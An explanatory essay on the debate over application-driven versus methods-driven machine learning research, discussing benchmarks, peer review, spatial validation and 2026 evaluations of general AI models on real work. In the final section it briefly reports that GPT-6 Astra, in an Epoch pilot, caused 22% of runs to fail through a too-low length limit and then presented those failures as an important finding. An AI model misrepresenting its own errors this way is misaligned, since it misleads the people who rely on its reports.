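# David Rolnick's argument for application-driven innovation in machine learning research

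## The 2024 paper and the debate it joined

Machine learning programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Most machine learning researchers look for general algorithms and compare them on shared test problems. Others start with one practical problem, such as mapping farmland from satellite images or identifying animals in photographs, and build the algorithm around it. In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) called the first approach methods-driven research and the second application-driven machine learning (ADML). They argued that the field undervalues ADML when it reviews papers, hires researchers and teaches students. Their summary for general readers, Mila's *AI Research Driven by Real-World Problems* (2024), presents the two approaches as complementary.

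David Rolnick is a computer scientist at McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He was the lead author of "Tackling climate change with machine learning", a long survey published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2022. That year he also gave a conference tutorial on the subject with Priya Donti, a co-author of the 2024 paper. The other authors include Alán Aspuru-Guzik (chemistry and materials), Marzyeh Ghassemi (health), Sara Beery (ecology), Hannah Kerner (agriculture and satellite data) and Claire Monteleoni (climate). All eleven hold posts at universities or research institutes in Canada, the United States and France. Most of them do the kind of work the paper defends, so they know its difficulties firsthand and stand to gain if the field accepts their view.

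Rolnick and his coauthors posted a preprint, a version released ahead of formal publication, in March 2024. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's two most prestigious long-running conferences, published the paper that July, with the word *Position* added to its title. The conference version was also more sharply worded. The March abstract opens with the spread of applications, while the conference abstract opens with the charge that the field has "systemically under-valued" application-driven research. A revised preprint followed in December 2025.

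That added word refers to a track that ICML ran for the first time in 2024. ICML defines a position paper as one that argues for a view about what the field should do, whereas papers in the main track report advances already made. The organisers explained, in a notice carried by the IEEE Information Theory Society, that many of the most important discussions were taking place outside technical papers. Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, told reviewers to look for a clear position, supported by reasons and evidence, on an important topic likely to start a useful discussion. Reviewers did not have to agree with the position, so acceptance means that they found the argument worth hearing, not that it is right. Florian Karl and three colleagues made a related case in a talk listed in ICML's *Oral 1B Positions on How We Do Machine Learning Research*. They argued that predictive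 performance alone is a poor guide to a paper's worth and called on the field to publish negative results.

### Benchmarks and peer review

A benchmark is a fixed dataset or simulated task, with a fixed score, on which researchers compare many methods. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the standard example. Its makers gathered pictures from the internet and had people label what each one shows. A researcher fits an algorithm to one part of the collection, the training data, and then runs it on a held-out test set, meaning pictures that the algorithm did not see in training. The separation matters because an algorithm can do well on its training examples by memorising them, which says little about how it will handle new ones. The usual score is accuracy:

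accuracy = correct answers on the test set ÷ number of examples in the test set

Suppose the test set has 10,000 pictures. A method that labels 9,000 of them correctly scores 90%, and one that labels 9,100 correctly scores 91% and ranks higher. Researchers call the top-ranked method "state of the art". Every picture counts equally, so 100 more correct labels add one percentage point whether the pictures show common dogs or a rare bird that an ecologist needs to find. Benchmarks for software agents work similarly, but they use a simulated task instead of pictures and measure accumulated reward instead of accuracy.

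The great advantage of shared benchmarks is that teams who have never met can compare their results, provided they follow the same procedure. Shared benchmarks also concentrate attention on a few datasets and tasks. By Rolnick and colleagues' count, just three benchmarks received a total of 26,000 citations in 2023: ImageNet, MS COCO (everyday scenes with the objects marked) and the OpenAI Gym (simulated tasks for agents).

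Conferences then decide which results count as good research. For its 2024 meeting, ICML asked for papers of eight pages plus references and appendices, and it ran double-blind reviewing, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Other researchers in the field assess each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher called an area chair weighs the exchange and recommends a decision. Accepted papers had to contain "novel results of significant interest to the machine learning community", and much of the dispute over applied work is about how reviewers read that phrase. The same call for papers said that ICML welcomed strong application papers "even if there is no new method or theory". Rolnick and colleagues therefore blame the guidelines less than the way reviewers interpret them.

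In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) describe acceptance at ICML and the similarly prestigious NeurIPS as a valuable commodity used to evaluate researchers. They add that authors typically write to win approval from reviewers in their own community. If those reviewers share a preference for new algorithms with high benchmark scores, that preference will influence who gets hired, and some of the people hired will review later papers.

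### Complaints before 2024

Researchers have worried about judging methods by their accuracy on shared datasets for almost as long as those datasets have existed. In 1992 Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, objected that researchers measured accuracy on a standard set of datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who later chaired ICML's position paper track, quoted him in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012). She asked whether the field even wanted to change, and backed the complaint with a count.

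She surveyed 152 papers from ICML 2011, leaving out those shared with other conferences. Of these, 148 included experiments. Fifty-seven of the 148 used synthetic data, which researchers generate themselves, and 55 used datasets from the UCI archive, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Thirty-four used only synthetic or UCI data. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from.

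The argument rests mostly on the last of these figures. The other 114 papers with experiments used at least some data from elsewhere, so the count does not show that the field tested only on toy problems, or how much of the other data came from different standard collections. It covers one year of one conference, and Wagstaff gives no rule for what qualified as interpretation. But she found only one paper in 148 that interpreted its results, and even if she had missed ten others, more than nine in ten would still have reported scores without interpreting them.

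Wagstaff offered two explanations. Interpreting results is hard because very few of the people who test algorithms on flower measurements are botanists. Reviewers also did not ask which kinds of case a method got wrong, or why the authors had picked those datasets. She pointed out that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. Using the same score everywhere made the problem worse, because the same number means different things in different applications. An accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more.

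Wagstaff also argued that reviewers treated only the algorithm and experiments as a contribution to machine learning, which gave researchers little reason to see a project through to practical use. Before that stage, someone has to phrase the problem, collect data and choose which features to use. Afterwards, someone has to interpret the results, tell potential users about them and persuade those users to adopt the method. One team that did carry on had worked with doctors on detecting oxygen deprivation in babies during labour. Its system could have caught half of the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false-positive rate of 7.5%, and the team was moving on to clinical trials. Wagstaff wanted the field to measure more of its work by money saved or lives preserved, and she proposed publishing short comments on a project's usefulness by domain experts who had no part in it.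 She also set six "Impact Challenges", among them $100 million saved through better decisions and a human life saved through a diagnosis that a machine learning system recommended.

Deep learning took off in the same year, and according to Hannah Kerner, later one of Rolnick's co-authors, the gap widened. Her 2020 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, *Too many AI researchers think real-world problems are not relevant*, quoted a review she had received from NeurIPS. The reviewer praised the problem as original and highly motivating, but objected that "it is an application and the significance seems limited" for machine learning researchers. Kerner wrote that she had often received this objection. She argued that even a hint of the word "application" puts reviewers off, and that researchers who write such papers can realistically hope only for workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference,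 which attract less attention. To counter the idea that applications are a sideline, she cited the first image of a black hole and the most accurate predictions of protein structure, both of which relied on machine learning.

Her evidence is testimony. A quoted review shows that at least one reviewer reasoned this way, and the essay's opening treats the experience as common among applied researchers. But this evidence can't establish a rejection rate or show how often reviewers reject applied papers for ordinary weaknesses.

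A related criticism, about how machine learning affects people once it is in use, was gaining ground in the same period. Fortune's *A.I. needs to get real and other takeaways from this year's NeurIPS* (2020) reported that Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech used the conference's opening keynote to urge researchers to pay more attention to the real-world consequences of their work. Birhane and colleagues provided the most systematic evidence for that criticism in a study released as a preprint in 2021 and published at a conference on fairness and accountability in 2022.

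They took the 100 most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, more than 3,500 sentences in all. For every sentence they recorded which values it promoted, counting as a value any property treated as desirable in machine learning research, such as speed or novelty. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, then worked through ten papers together and added new values as they found them. They also graded each paper on how well it connected its project to a need in society and on whether it discussed possible harm.

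The papers most often promoted performance (96%), followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. While 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need, 17% named one without explaining how the work connected to it, 11% gave some explanation and 4% gave a rigorous one. Two of the hundred papers mentioned that the work might do harm. The finding closest to Kerner's complaint is that the papers mostly advertised a new method or a new theoretical result, and very few presented the use of an existing method in a new field as their contribution.

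Two annotators independently coded 40% of the papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.60 on societal need, 0.79 on the discussion of harm and 0.45 on the list of values in each paper, where 1 is perfect agreement. The broad ranking is therefore more reliable than any single percentage, and gaps as wide as 96% against zero do not depend on fine judgements. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation for the argument about applied work. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers, on the grounds that these reflect and shape the field's values. General methods probably collect more citations than applied work because more people can reuse them, so the sample may well make the field look more inward than its full output was. The sample also contains only accepted papers, so it cannot show what reviewers rejected. The figures on harm are also dated. By 2024 ICML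 required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, although it supplied a stock sentence, saying that no consequence needed highlighting, which authors could use where they thought it fitted.

### What the 2024 paper added

Rolnick and colleagues cite both Wagstaff and Birhane and adopted much of their diagnosis. Their March 2024 preprint describes the objections that applied papers meet as familiar to anyone who has submitted one, but does not report how often reviewers raise them. Earlier critics had mostly said what was wrong with benchmark research. Rolnick and colleagues named an alternative and contrasted its tasks, measures of success, use of outside knowledge and algorithm design with those of methods-driven research. The name is useful because a reviewer or hiring committee that has no category for a piece of work will tend to judge it as a weak example of a category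 it knows.

The advice is also more specific than Wagstaff's, and the authors group it by who would have to act on it. They advise reviewers on how to interpret the usual criteria, such as originality and significance, for applied papers. They explain to employers why an applied researcher may have fewer publications, and they urge teachers to take students through at least one project from framing the problem to putting a system into use.

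Rolnick and colleagues also differ from Wagstaff, less obviously, in what they expect applied work to prove. Wagstaff wanted the field to judge itself by its effects on the outside world. Rolnick and colleagues accept that a paper at a machine learning conference must matter to machine learning, and that many applied papers belong in the journals of the field they serve. They therefore argue by the same standard as Kerner's reviewer, which commits them to a claim Wagstaff did not need: that researchers who start from a real problem also come up with ideas useful to the rest of machine learning.

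## The authors' case for starting from a real problem

Rolnick and colleagues write that machine learning researchers are often surprised when an algorithm that does well on standard benchmarks falls short on a real task. They describe four habits of methods-driven research: relying on a few benchmarks, judging results by a few measures, preferring very large datasets, and designing algorithms to work regardless of where the data came from. For each, they explain what application-driven researchers do instead.

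### Four contrasts

Rolnick and colleagues count defining the task as part of the research. A benchmark comes with a task already defined, but a researcher working with an ecologist or a grid operator has to define it first. Sara Beery gave an example in a spring 2026 lecture on their paper. Software can identify the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, but ecologists also want to know which sites a species occupies. Answering that requires another model that accounts for the chance that an animal was there and the camera missed it.

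Applied researchers build benchmarks too, such as MIMIC-CXR for chest X-rays and Grid2Op for running power grids. Rolnick and colleagues welcome them but argue that no fixed set could cover every real use. With many different benchmarks, though, results become hard to compare. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers on models trained on satellite or aerial images and meant for many mapping tasks. The papers used 401 benchmarks in total, and about a third of the papers used none of the ten most common. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, apparently under the same procedure. In 47 of those cases, the scores differed by five points or more. Hannah Kerner, who also co-wrote this audit, and her colleagues want a shared core of tests with specialised ones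 on top. The audited models are meant for general use, so the audit doesn't evaluate ADML itself, but it suggests that applied fields need common benchmarks as much as other fields do.

The authors' clearest example is about how to score a model. Land-cover mapping labels every point in a satellite image as forest, field, water or something else. Biodiversity monitoring often means identifying animals in photographs. A methods researcher would call both tasks image classification and report accuracy for each. Rolnick and colleagues point out that the amount of computing a model needs is a major factor in land-cover mapping, whereas ecologists need to know how far to trust each identification.

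Robinson, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale High-Resolution Land Cover Mapping with Multi-Resolution Data*, mapped land cover across the contiguous United States at a resolution of one metre, labelling 8 trillion pixels. Running their model took a week on 40 graphics processors and cost about $5,000. A conservation group had earlier spent ten months and $1.3 million mapping 2% of that area, partly by hand. At this scale, a small gain in accuracy can require much more computing. When Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, compared models on a dataset of high-resolution images, the best model scored 0.9 points higher than a smaller one but would need 5.9 times as much computing to map a million square kilometres. A mapping agency might well prefer the smaller model, even though it would rank lower on a benchmark.

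For animals, the consequences of a mistake matter more. In *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification*, Villon, Mouillot and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise 20 species of coral reef fish. Such networks often give wrong answers a score above 0.9, so a high score is weak evidence that an answer is right. The team used a second set of images to find a minimum score for each species, and replaced any answer that scored below it with "unsure". On 13,232 new images, the strictest version of this rule cut misidentifications from 22% to 2.98%. People then have to examine the "unsure" images. An ecologist may gladly accept that work, because a rare fish that the software mistakes for a common one can go missing from the survey. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit, because "unsure" never counts as a correct answer and so the rule can't raise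 the score.

Methods-driven research also tends to assume that more data is better. Applied researchers often can't get more, because a label may require someone to visit a field or a forest, so they draw on other knowledge of the problem. Robinson and colleagues had detailed labels for only one region in the Northeast, but they also had a coarser national map with a single label for each block 30 metres across. Where they had both, they calculated the average mix of land cover for each coarse label. Medium-intensity development, for instance, was 63% hard surface and 14% forest. They trained the network to produce roughly those proportions in places without detailed labels. They also added coarser satellite images, paired the labels with photographs from other years, and varied the colours at random. With all these changes, the accuracy of their largest network rose from 72% to 91% in a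 neighbouring area and from 62% to 93% in Iowa.

Knowledge of the problem can also shape the algorithm. In *Mission Critical*, Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) cite a land-cover network that matched or beat the best earlier results at nearly a hundredth of the usual size. Its designers used the fact that land cover at a point depends mostly on the colours and textures right around it, so the network did not need to process the whole scene. Beery's lecture includes work by her co-author Priya Donti on scheduling electricity supply, which must obey the physics of the grid and the limits of its equipment. Neural networks are fast but have difficulty meeting these constraints, so Donti builds in an optimisation step that makes the network take them into account.

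### One forest model, two tests

The choice of test data can matter even more than the choice of measure. Rolnick and colleagues warn that the usual practice, picking test examples at random, can greatly overstate how well a model will perform in places not covered by its training data. They cite Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), who measured this overstatement in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*.

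Ploton and colleagues wanted to know whether satellite and environmental data could predict forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. They had inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five central African countries, from which they calculated the average biomass of squares one kilometre across. After removing unreliable squares they had 28,225. They then trained a random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and averages their predictions. The inputs were nine satellite measurements and 27 facts about climate, terrain and soil. They scored the predictions with R², calculated as

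R² = (correlation between measured and predicted biomass)²

which is 1 when the two rise and fall perfectly together and 0 when they are unrelated.

In the first test, they divided the squares at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. In the second, they divided the squares by location into 44 clusters, each up to 150 kilometres across, and held back one whole cluster at a time for testing. Both tests used the same model, inputs and forests. The typical error below is the square root of the average squared error.

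| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Separate regions | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, always predicting the training average | – | 82.0 |

The model accounts for more than half of the variation in biomass in the first test, but in the second its typical error is only about 5% smaller than the error from ignoring the satellite data and always guessing the average.

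The random test overstates the model's accuracy because nearby forests resemble each other. In these data, the biomass of two squares remained correlated up to about 120 kilometres apart. A random split scatters the test squares among the training squares, so nearly every test square has training squares close by. Climate, terrain and satellite readings also vary gradually across the land, so a combination of 36 such values roughly identifies a location. Ploton and colleagues checked this by predicting each square's coordinates from the same inputs, and they came within about 25 kilometres. The model could therefore use the inputs to locate a square roughly and predict its biomass from that of its neighbours, without learning how biomass affects satellite readings. This method would not work in a region with no training squares.

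Two further checks support this explanation. A random forest given only latitude and longitude did about as well as the full model. When the team removed all training squares within a certain distance of each test square, R² fell from 0.50 with no squares removed to about 0.15 at a distance of 50 kilometres, and almost to zero beyond 100 kilometres.

The right test depends on what the map is for. Rolf and colleagues accept that random splits can suit a map that fills gaps between surveyed sites. But a carbon map of the whole tropics has to cover regions that nobody surveyed, so the second test gives a better estimate of its accuracy. The same model can be useful for one purpose and nearly useless for the other, and a researcher can't tell from a table of numbers alone which purpose applies.

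But applied researchers do not always get this right. Random splits had been common practice for a decade in mapping tropical biomass, among people trying to solve exactly this problem. Ploton and colleagues found a similar weakness in a global map of nematode worms. The map's makers reported an R² of 0.86, but coordinates alone gave 0.80. Even a test on properly separated data can mislead. Beery's lecture describes a neural network that predicted small-scale ocean flows on unseen data better than a formula from physics did, but made little difference when researchers ran it inside a full ocean model. Starting from a real problem gives researchers a reason to look for such failures, but does not ensure that they will.

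### Random forests and Vision Transformers

The paper claims that a simple random forest works better than a Vision Transformer in many satellite-mapping problems. A Vision Transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other, has been among the most admired designs in computer vision. If the claim held widely, it would be strong evidence that benchmark success is a poor guide to practice. However, the March 2024 preprint supports the claim only by citing the paper that introduced Vision Transformers, which was written too early to document their later failures in mapping.

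Robinson and colleagues, whom the authors cite for a different point, tested random forests on land cover. They compared them with U-Nets, an older type of network, and the forests mostly lost. Trained on Maryland and tested on the northern part of the Chesapeake Bay region, the forest labelled 37% of pixels correctly, against 78% for the largest U-Net. With the team's extra data, the best figures were 78% and 91%, although the forest could not use the coarse national labels as the networks did. The exception was among models trained on the southern Chesapeake without extra data and applied to Iowa, where the forest scored 72% and beat every U-Net but lost to another network. These results don't test Vision Transformers directly, but they give the claim little support.

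More recent work has mostly compared neural networks with each other. In *Ecological mapping with geospatial foundation models* (2026), two Vision Transformers trained on satellite data scored 0.74 and 0.75 at mapping the density of forest cover, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A ResNet, an older type of image network, scored 0.54. Lehmann and colleagues, again including Kerner, tested 100 models, none of them a random forest, on satellite and aerial images. A Vision Transformer trained on ordinary web images had the best average rank on tasks that require a label for every pixel. It scored 52.7 on one set of aerial images, compared with 43.4 for a specialised satellite model. But the specialised model scored higher, 88.8 to 76.3, on a flood-mapping task that used wavelengths invisible to an ordinary camera.

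This points to a narrower, better-supported claim that methods tailored to satellites help most when the sensor records something that photographs do not. Rolf and colleagues had made that argument in 2024, noting that one common satellite sensor records 13 channels, whereas standard image networks expect three. Other comparisons differ on how much tailoring helps. *Earth AI* (2025), from Google, reports an average gain of 14.93% from pretraining on satellite and aerial images instead of ImageNet, under nearly identical training set-ups. But *Revisiting Pre-trained Remote Sensing Model Benchmarks* (2024) found that resizing and rescaling the images properly raised accuracy by 32 points on one dataset and 11 on another. Networks pretrained on ImageNet remained competitive with those steps, so some general models may have seemed to fail only because researchers had not prepared the images properly.

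### From one problem to the rest of the field

Better maps alone would not satisfy Kerner's NeurIPS reviewer. Rolnick and colleagues offer three methods and a dataset to show that ideas from applied work also reach the rest of machine learning.

By their account, the first method, the Fourier Neural Operator, began as a way to solve the equations of fluid flow. Conventional simulation solves these equations step by step, which is slow. The network instead learns from solved examples to go straight from the starting conditions to the answer. It breaks the input into waves of different lengths, adjusts the longer ones with learned weights, and puts the result back together. Nothing in that procedure is specific to fluids, and researchers have since used it to predict stresses in composite materials and, in a project that included Rolnick, to sharpen coarse climate data.

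U-Net's designers built it for biomedical images, in which a researcher may want to outline every cell. It shrinks the image in stages to capture the overall scene, then enlarges it again, bringing back fine detail from the earlier stages to keep the outlines sharp. Robinson and colleagues used a version of it for their land-cover map of the United States, a clear example of a method spreading from medicine to another field.

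Physics-informed neural networks combine measurements with a known physical law. During training, the network pays one penalty for missing the measurements and another for breaking the equation:

total penalty = mismatch with the data + mismatch with the equation

The equation supplies some of the information missing from the scarce data. The method first appeared in a physics journal, and the wider family of physics-informed methods now extends to weather and climate models.

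The iNaturalist dataset came out of research on identifying species in photographs. It has many pictures of a few species and very few of most, a pattern called a long-tailed distribution that occurs in many other problems. The dataset has entered the mainstream as a popular benchmark for whether algorithms can learn rare categories, which fits the authors' view that the two kinds of research contribute to each other.

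In their article for Mila, the authors rank the three methods among the biggest recent innovations in machine learning. But some of them are debatable examples of application-driven work. The papers that introduced Fourier Neural Operators and physics-informed networks have titles about whole classes of differential equations, which suggest a search for general methods at least as much as work for a particular user. The Fourier Neural Operator paper also appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, so it is a poor example of work that the field excluded.

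In her lecture, Beery broadens the category of application-driven research further. She grants that general designs have spread widely, with ResNets moving from photographs to audio and microscopy, and Transformers from language to video and molecules. But she suggests that these designs, too, arguably began with an application. If recognising everyday photographs counts as an application, however, much of the work on ImageNet becomes application-driven, even though ImageNet is the authors' standard example of methods-driven research. Under the 2024 paper's stricter definition, which requires the needs of a real use to determine the design and the tests, ResNet is a success for methods-driven research.

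The four examples were also chosen because they succeeded. Rolnick and colleagues do not count the applied methods that never left their original field, or compare them with the general methods that nobody adopted. They suggest that real problems may have more structure in common with each other than with artificial benchmarks, which would explain why a method built for one problem works on others. U-Net fits that idea, but four chosen successes cannot test it. The examples do support the more modest conclusion that a method built for one narrow problem may turn out to be widely useful. That is enough to answer a dismissive reviewer, because it means a method's origin is not a good enough reason to reject it.

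Rolnick and colleagues add, more tentatively, that applications could make the field less prone to fashion. Many researchers end up working on variations of the same technique, and judging new methods on a wide range of real tasks might keep the field from narrowing. The evidence from satellite mapping is discouraging. Rolf and colleagues complain that researchers there favour large, fashionable models designed for other kinds of data and adapt them very little. Foundation models then spread quickly through the same field, and by Corley and colleagues' count, the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Having many real problems to work on didn't stop applied researchers from following the trend, though it did help some of them notice its faults.

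The field can pursue both approaches, and in the Mila article the authors say that each often builds on the other. In the fish study, for example, Villon and colleagues used a ResNet, the design that had won the 2015 ImageNet competition, and borrowed the idea that an algorithm may give no answer from earlier work on classification. Their contribution was a way to set the threshold for each species according to which mistakes were acceptable in a marine survey.

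## Replies from defenders of general methods and advocates of responsible research

Some critics of Rolnick and colleagues think general methods and shared benchmarks deserve their central place. Others welcome application-driven work but want researchers to answer to the people it affects. A 2025 ICML position paper by Sarah Hartman and three colleagues takes the second view and replies to Rolnick and colleagues' 2024 paper. The defenders of general methods were not replying to that paper. Rich Sutton published his essay five years earlier, and Moritz Hardt's studies are about how far ImageNet results hold elsewhere.

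### Computing power and built-in knowledge

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computing power have beaten the alternatives by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so building in knowledge of the problem seems like one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, methods that improve with more computing overtake those that depend on their designers' knowledge. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but argues that its benefits later level off. He adds that it can even hold back progress by complicating the method and taking time away from work on methods that scale.

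His evidence is historical. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same pattern twenty years later, combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes.

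If Sutton is right, two of the four habits that Rolnick and colleagues recommend are harder to justify, namely drawing on domain knowledge and fitting the algorithm to the problem. His argument does not apply to the other two, defining the task and choosing how to measure success, because the rules of chess and Go had already settled both. Programs could also generate unlimited training data for those games by playing themselves, but more computing cannot provide measurements of trees in a forest that nobody has visited. A conservation agency that needs a map this year may care only about the short term, in which Sutton agrees that knowledge helps.

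Results in satellite mapping partly support the defenders of general methods. Lehmann and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary web images can beat specialised models at labelling every pixel, though not always when the sensor records more than a photograph does.

Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research*, discuss Sutton's essay among the views opposed to theirs. They object that it pushes social, ethical and domain-specific concerns aside and encourages the belief that AI can and should develop without them. They add that when many systems reuse a few foundation models, defects in those models spread to the systems built on them. These objections concern the consequences of following Sutton's advice. None of them contradicts his account of AI's history, and all of them could be true even if he is right about which methods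 perform best.

### Scores and rankings

Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, offers a narrower defence of benchmarks. A model's benchmark score may poorly predict its accuracy on other data, but the benchmark may still rank two models correctly. Researchers who use benchmarks to choose between methods mostly need the ranking.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) had already provided similar evidence by testing existing models on newly collected pictures. On one version of the new test, the 13 best models each lost between 0.5 and 1 percentage point of accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. However, this was a fairly gentle test because the researchers had tried to make the new pictures resemble the old ones.

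Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a harsher test in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, and trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and the size of each improvement over earlier designs was strongly correlated across the two datasets. The results also held when they adjusted already trained networks to the new data, a step called fine-tuning. They note that accuracy itself typically drops sharply after even small changes to a dataset.

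According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of what benchmark results can support, the comparison covered six designs. Six designs can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is very unlikely to be luck. But each was a landmark design that had improved on the ImageNet results of its time. Their order should be easier to preserve than that of two rival models released in the same month, and users often have to choose between such rivals.

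A stable ranking may also rest on a measure that few users would choose. The ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a model's five guesses. In a hypothetical example from the review, a photograph shows a dog sitting in a street. A model that guesses two breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign can be marked wrong, although every guess is plausible. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label.

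Hardt has reported a limit of ImageNet himself. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated the dataset using only captions to select pictures from a large web collection. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on this new version. They propose that this is because ImageNet's makers chose pictures by looking at them, which favoured simple, stereotypical examples of each category.

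### ImageNet gains on six practical tasks

None of this shows that a higher rank helps anyone with a practical task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether it does for image classification in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They chose six datasets, each collected to solve a particular problem rather than gathered from the web. One, from a team led by Sara Beery, contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras.

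They took 19 network designs whose accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 57% to 83%, trained them on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one on every task. They also searched extensively for the best training settings, so that no design would lose merely through poor preparation. Then they plotted each design's score on the practical task against its ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line through the designs above 70%. The slope of that line gives the usual return on a better benchmark score:

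difference in task score = slope × difference in ImageNet accuracy

The task scores run from 0 to 100, though each task has its own measure. The last column below shows the formula's result for a ten-point lead on ImageNet.

| Task | Training images | Slope | Gain from 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 22,582 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| Animals in automatic camera photographs | 14,071 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
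| Melanoma | 46,372 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 2,930 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, models with much better ImageNet scores performed little or no better. This can also happen when a task is so easy that every decent model is already close to the best possible score. To check for this, Fang and colleagues took four of their tasks from public competitions, where many teams had tried to get the best result they could.

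The eye-disease task illustrates the check. Its score measures agreement with clinicians' grades, and 1 is perfect. With larger images, extra data and more random variation of the training pictures, a 50-layer ResNet reached 0.896 and a 152-layer one 0.890. The competition's winners scored 0.936 by combining several models and adding 88,702 images from an earlier competition, among other changes. So there was room to improve, but using a better ImageNet design didn't raise the score. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images raised it by about 0.03 by itself, more than the line predicts for any gain in ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues found that on several of the tasks, extra training data or variations of this kind helped more than a newer network design.

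ImageNet accuracy and task scores were strongly correlated across all 19 designs, including the oldest, so early progress on the benchmark did carry over to the tasks. The doubt is about later progress. Among designs above 70% ImageNet accuracy, the correlations were weak, from 0.05 to 0.44, but cutting off the low end of a range usually weakens a correlation. The slopes are better evidence because the cutoff does not by itself flatten them. However, the camera-trap test used the same camera sites as the training data. An ecologist setting up cameras at new sites would need a harder test, for the reason Ploton and colleagues found in their forests.

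The ImageNot result and this one are compatible, because models can keep their ranking while the gaps between them shrink to almost nothing. On melanoma, for example, designs with better ImageNet scores tended to do better (a correlation of 0.44), but a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of only half a point. Salaudeen and Hardt also matched ImageNet's size of over a million images, while the largest practical dataset had fewer than 50,000.

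The origin of the pictures probably matters too. Simon Kornblith, one of the three authors, had earlier found that better ImageNet models brought consistent gains on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 consisted of pictures gathered from the web. They conclude that ImageNet accuracy may predict results well on other web pictures and less well on images from clinics, fields or satellites. That fits the warning from Rolnick and colleagues about benchmarks, but two of the six tasks did benefit, so benchmark gains sometimes transfer.

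### General-purpose models in 2026

The models in those studies sorted pictures into categories. The leading models of 2026 write software, analyse data and draft reports, so researchers now ask whether benchmark scores predict how well models do useful work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one index. It also tests models on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

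Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round tested six models on 11 tasks. The score is the share of requirements that a model's work meets, using the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding, and Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

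In November, Hong (2026) reported on the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two were level on Epoch's index, as Mowshowitz (2026) also noted in *AI #195*, so an employer who relied on the index would have missed this large difference.

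An index averages over strengths and weaknesses, which helps explain the gap. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that in the previous pair, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. That pair was close on the index and tied on Epoch's tasks, so the November result is one striking case and can't show how well the index predicts useful work in general.

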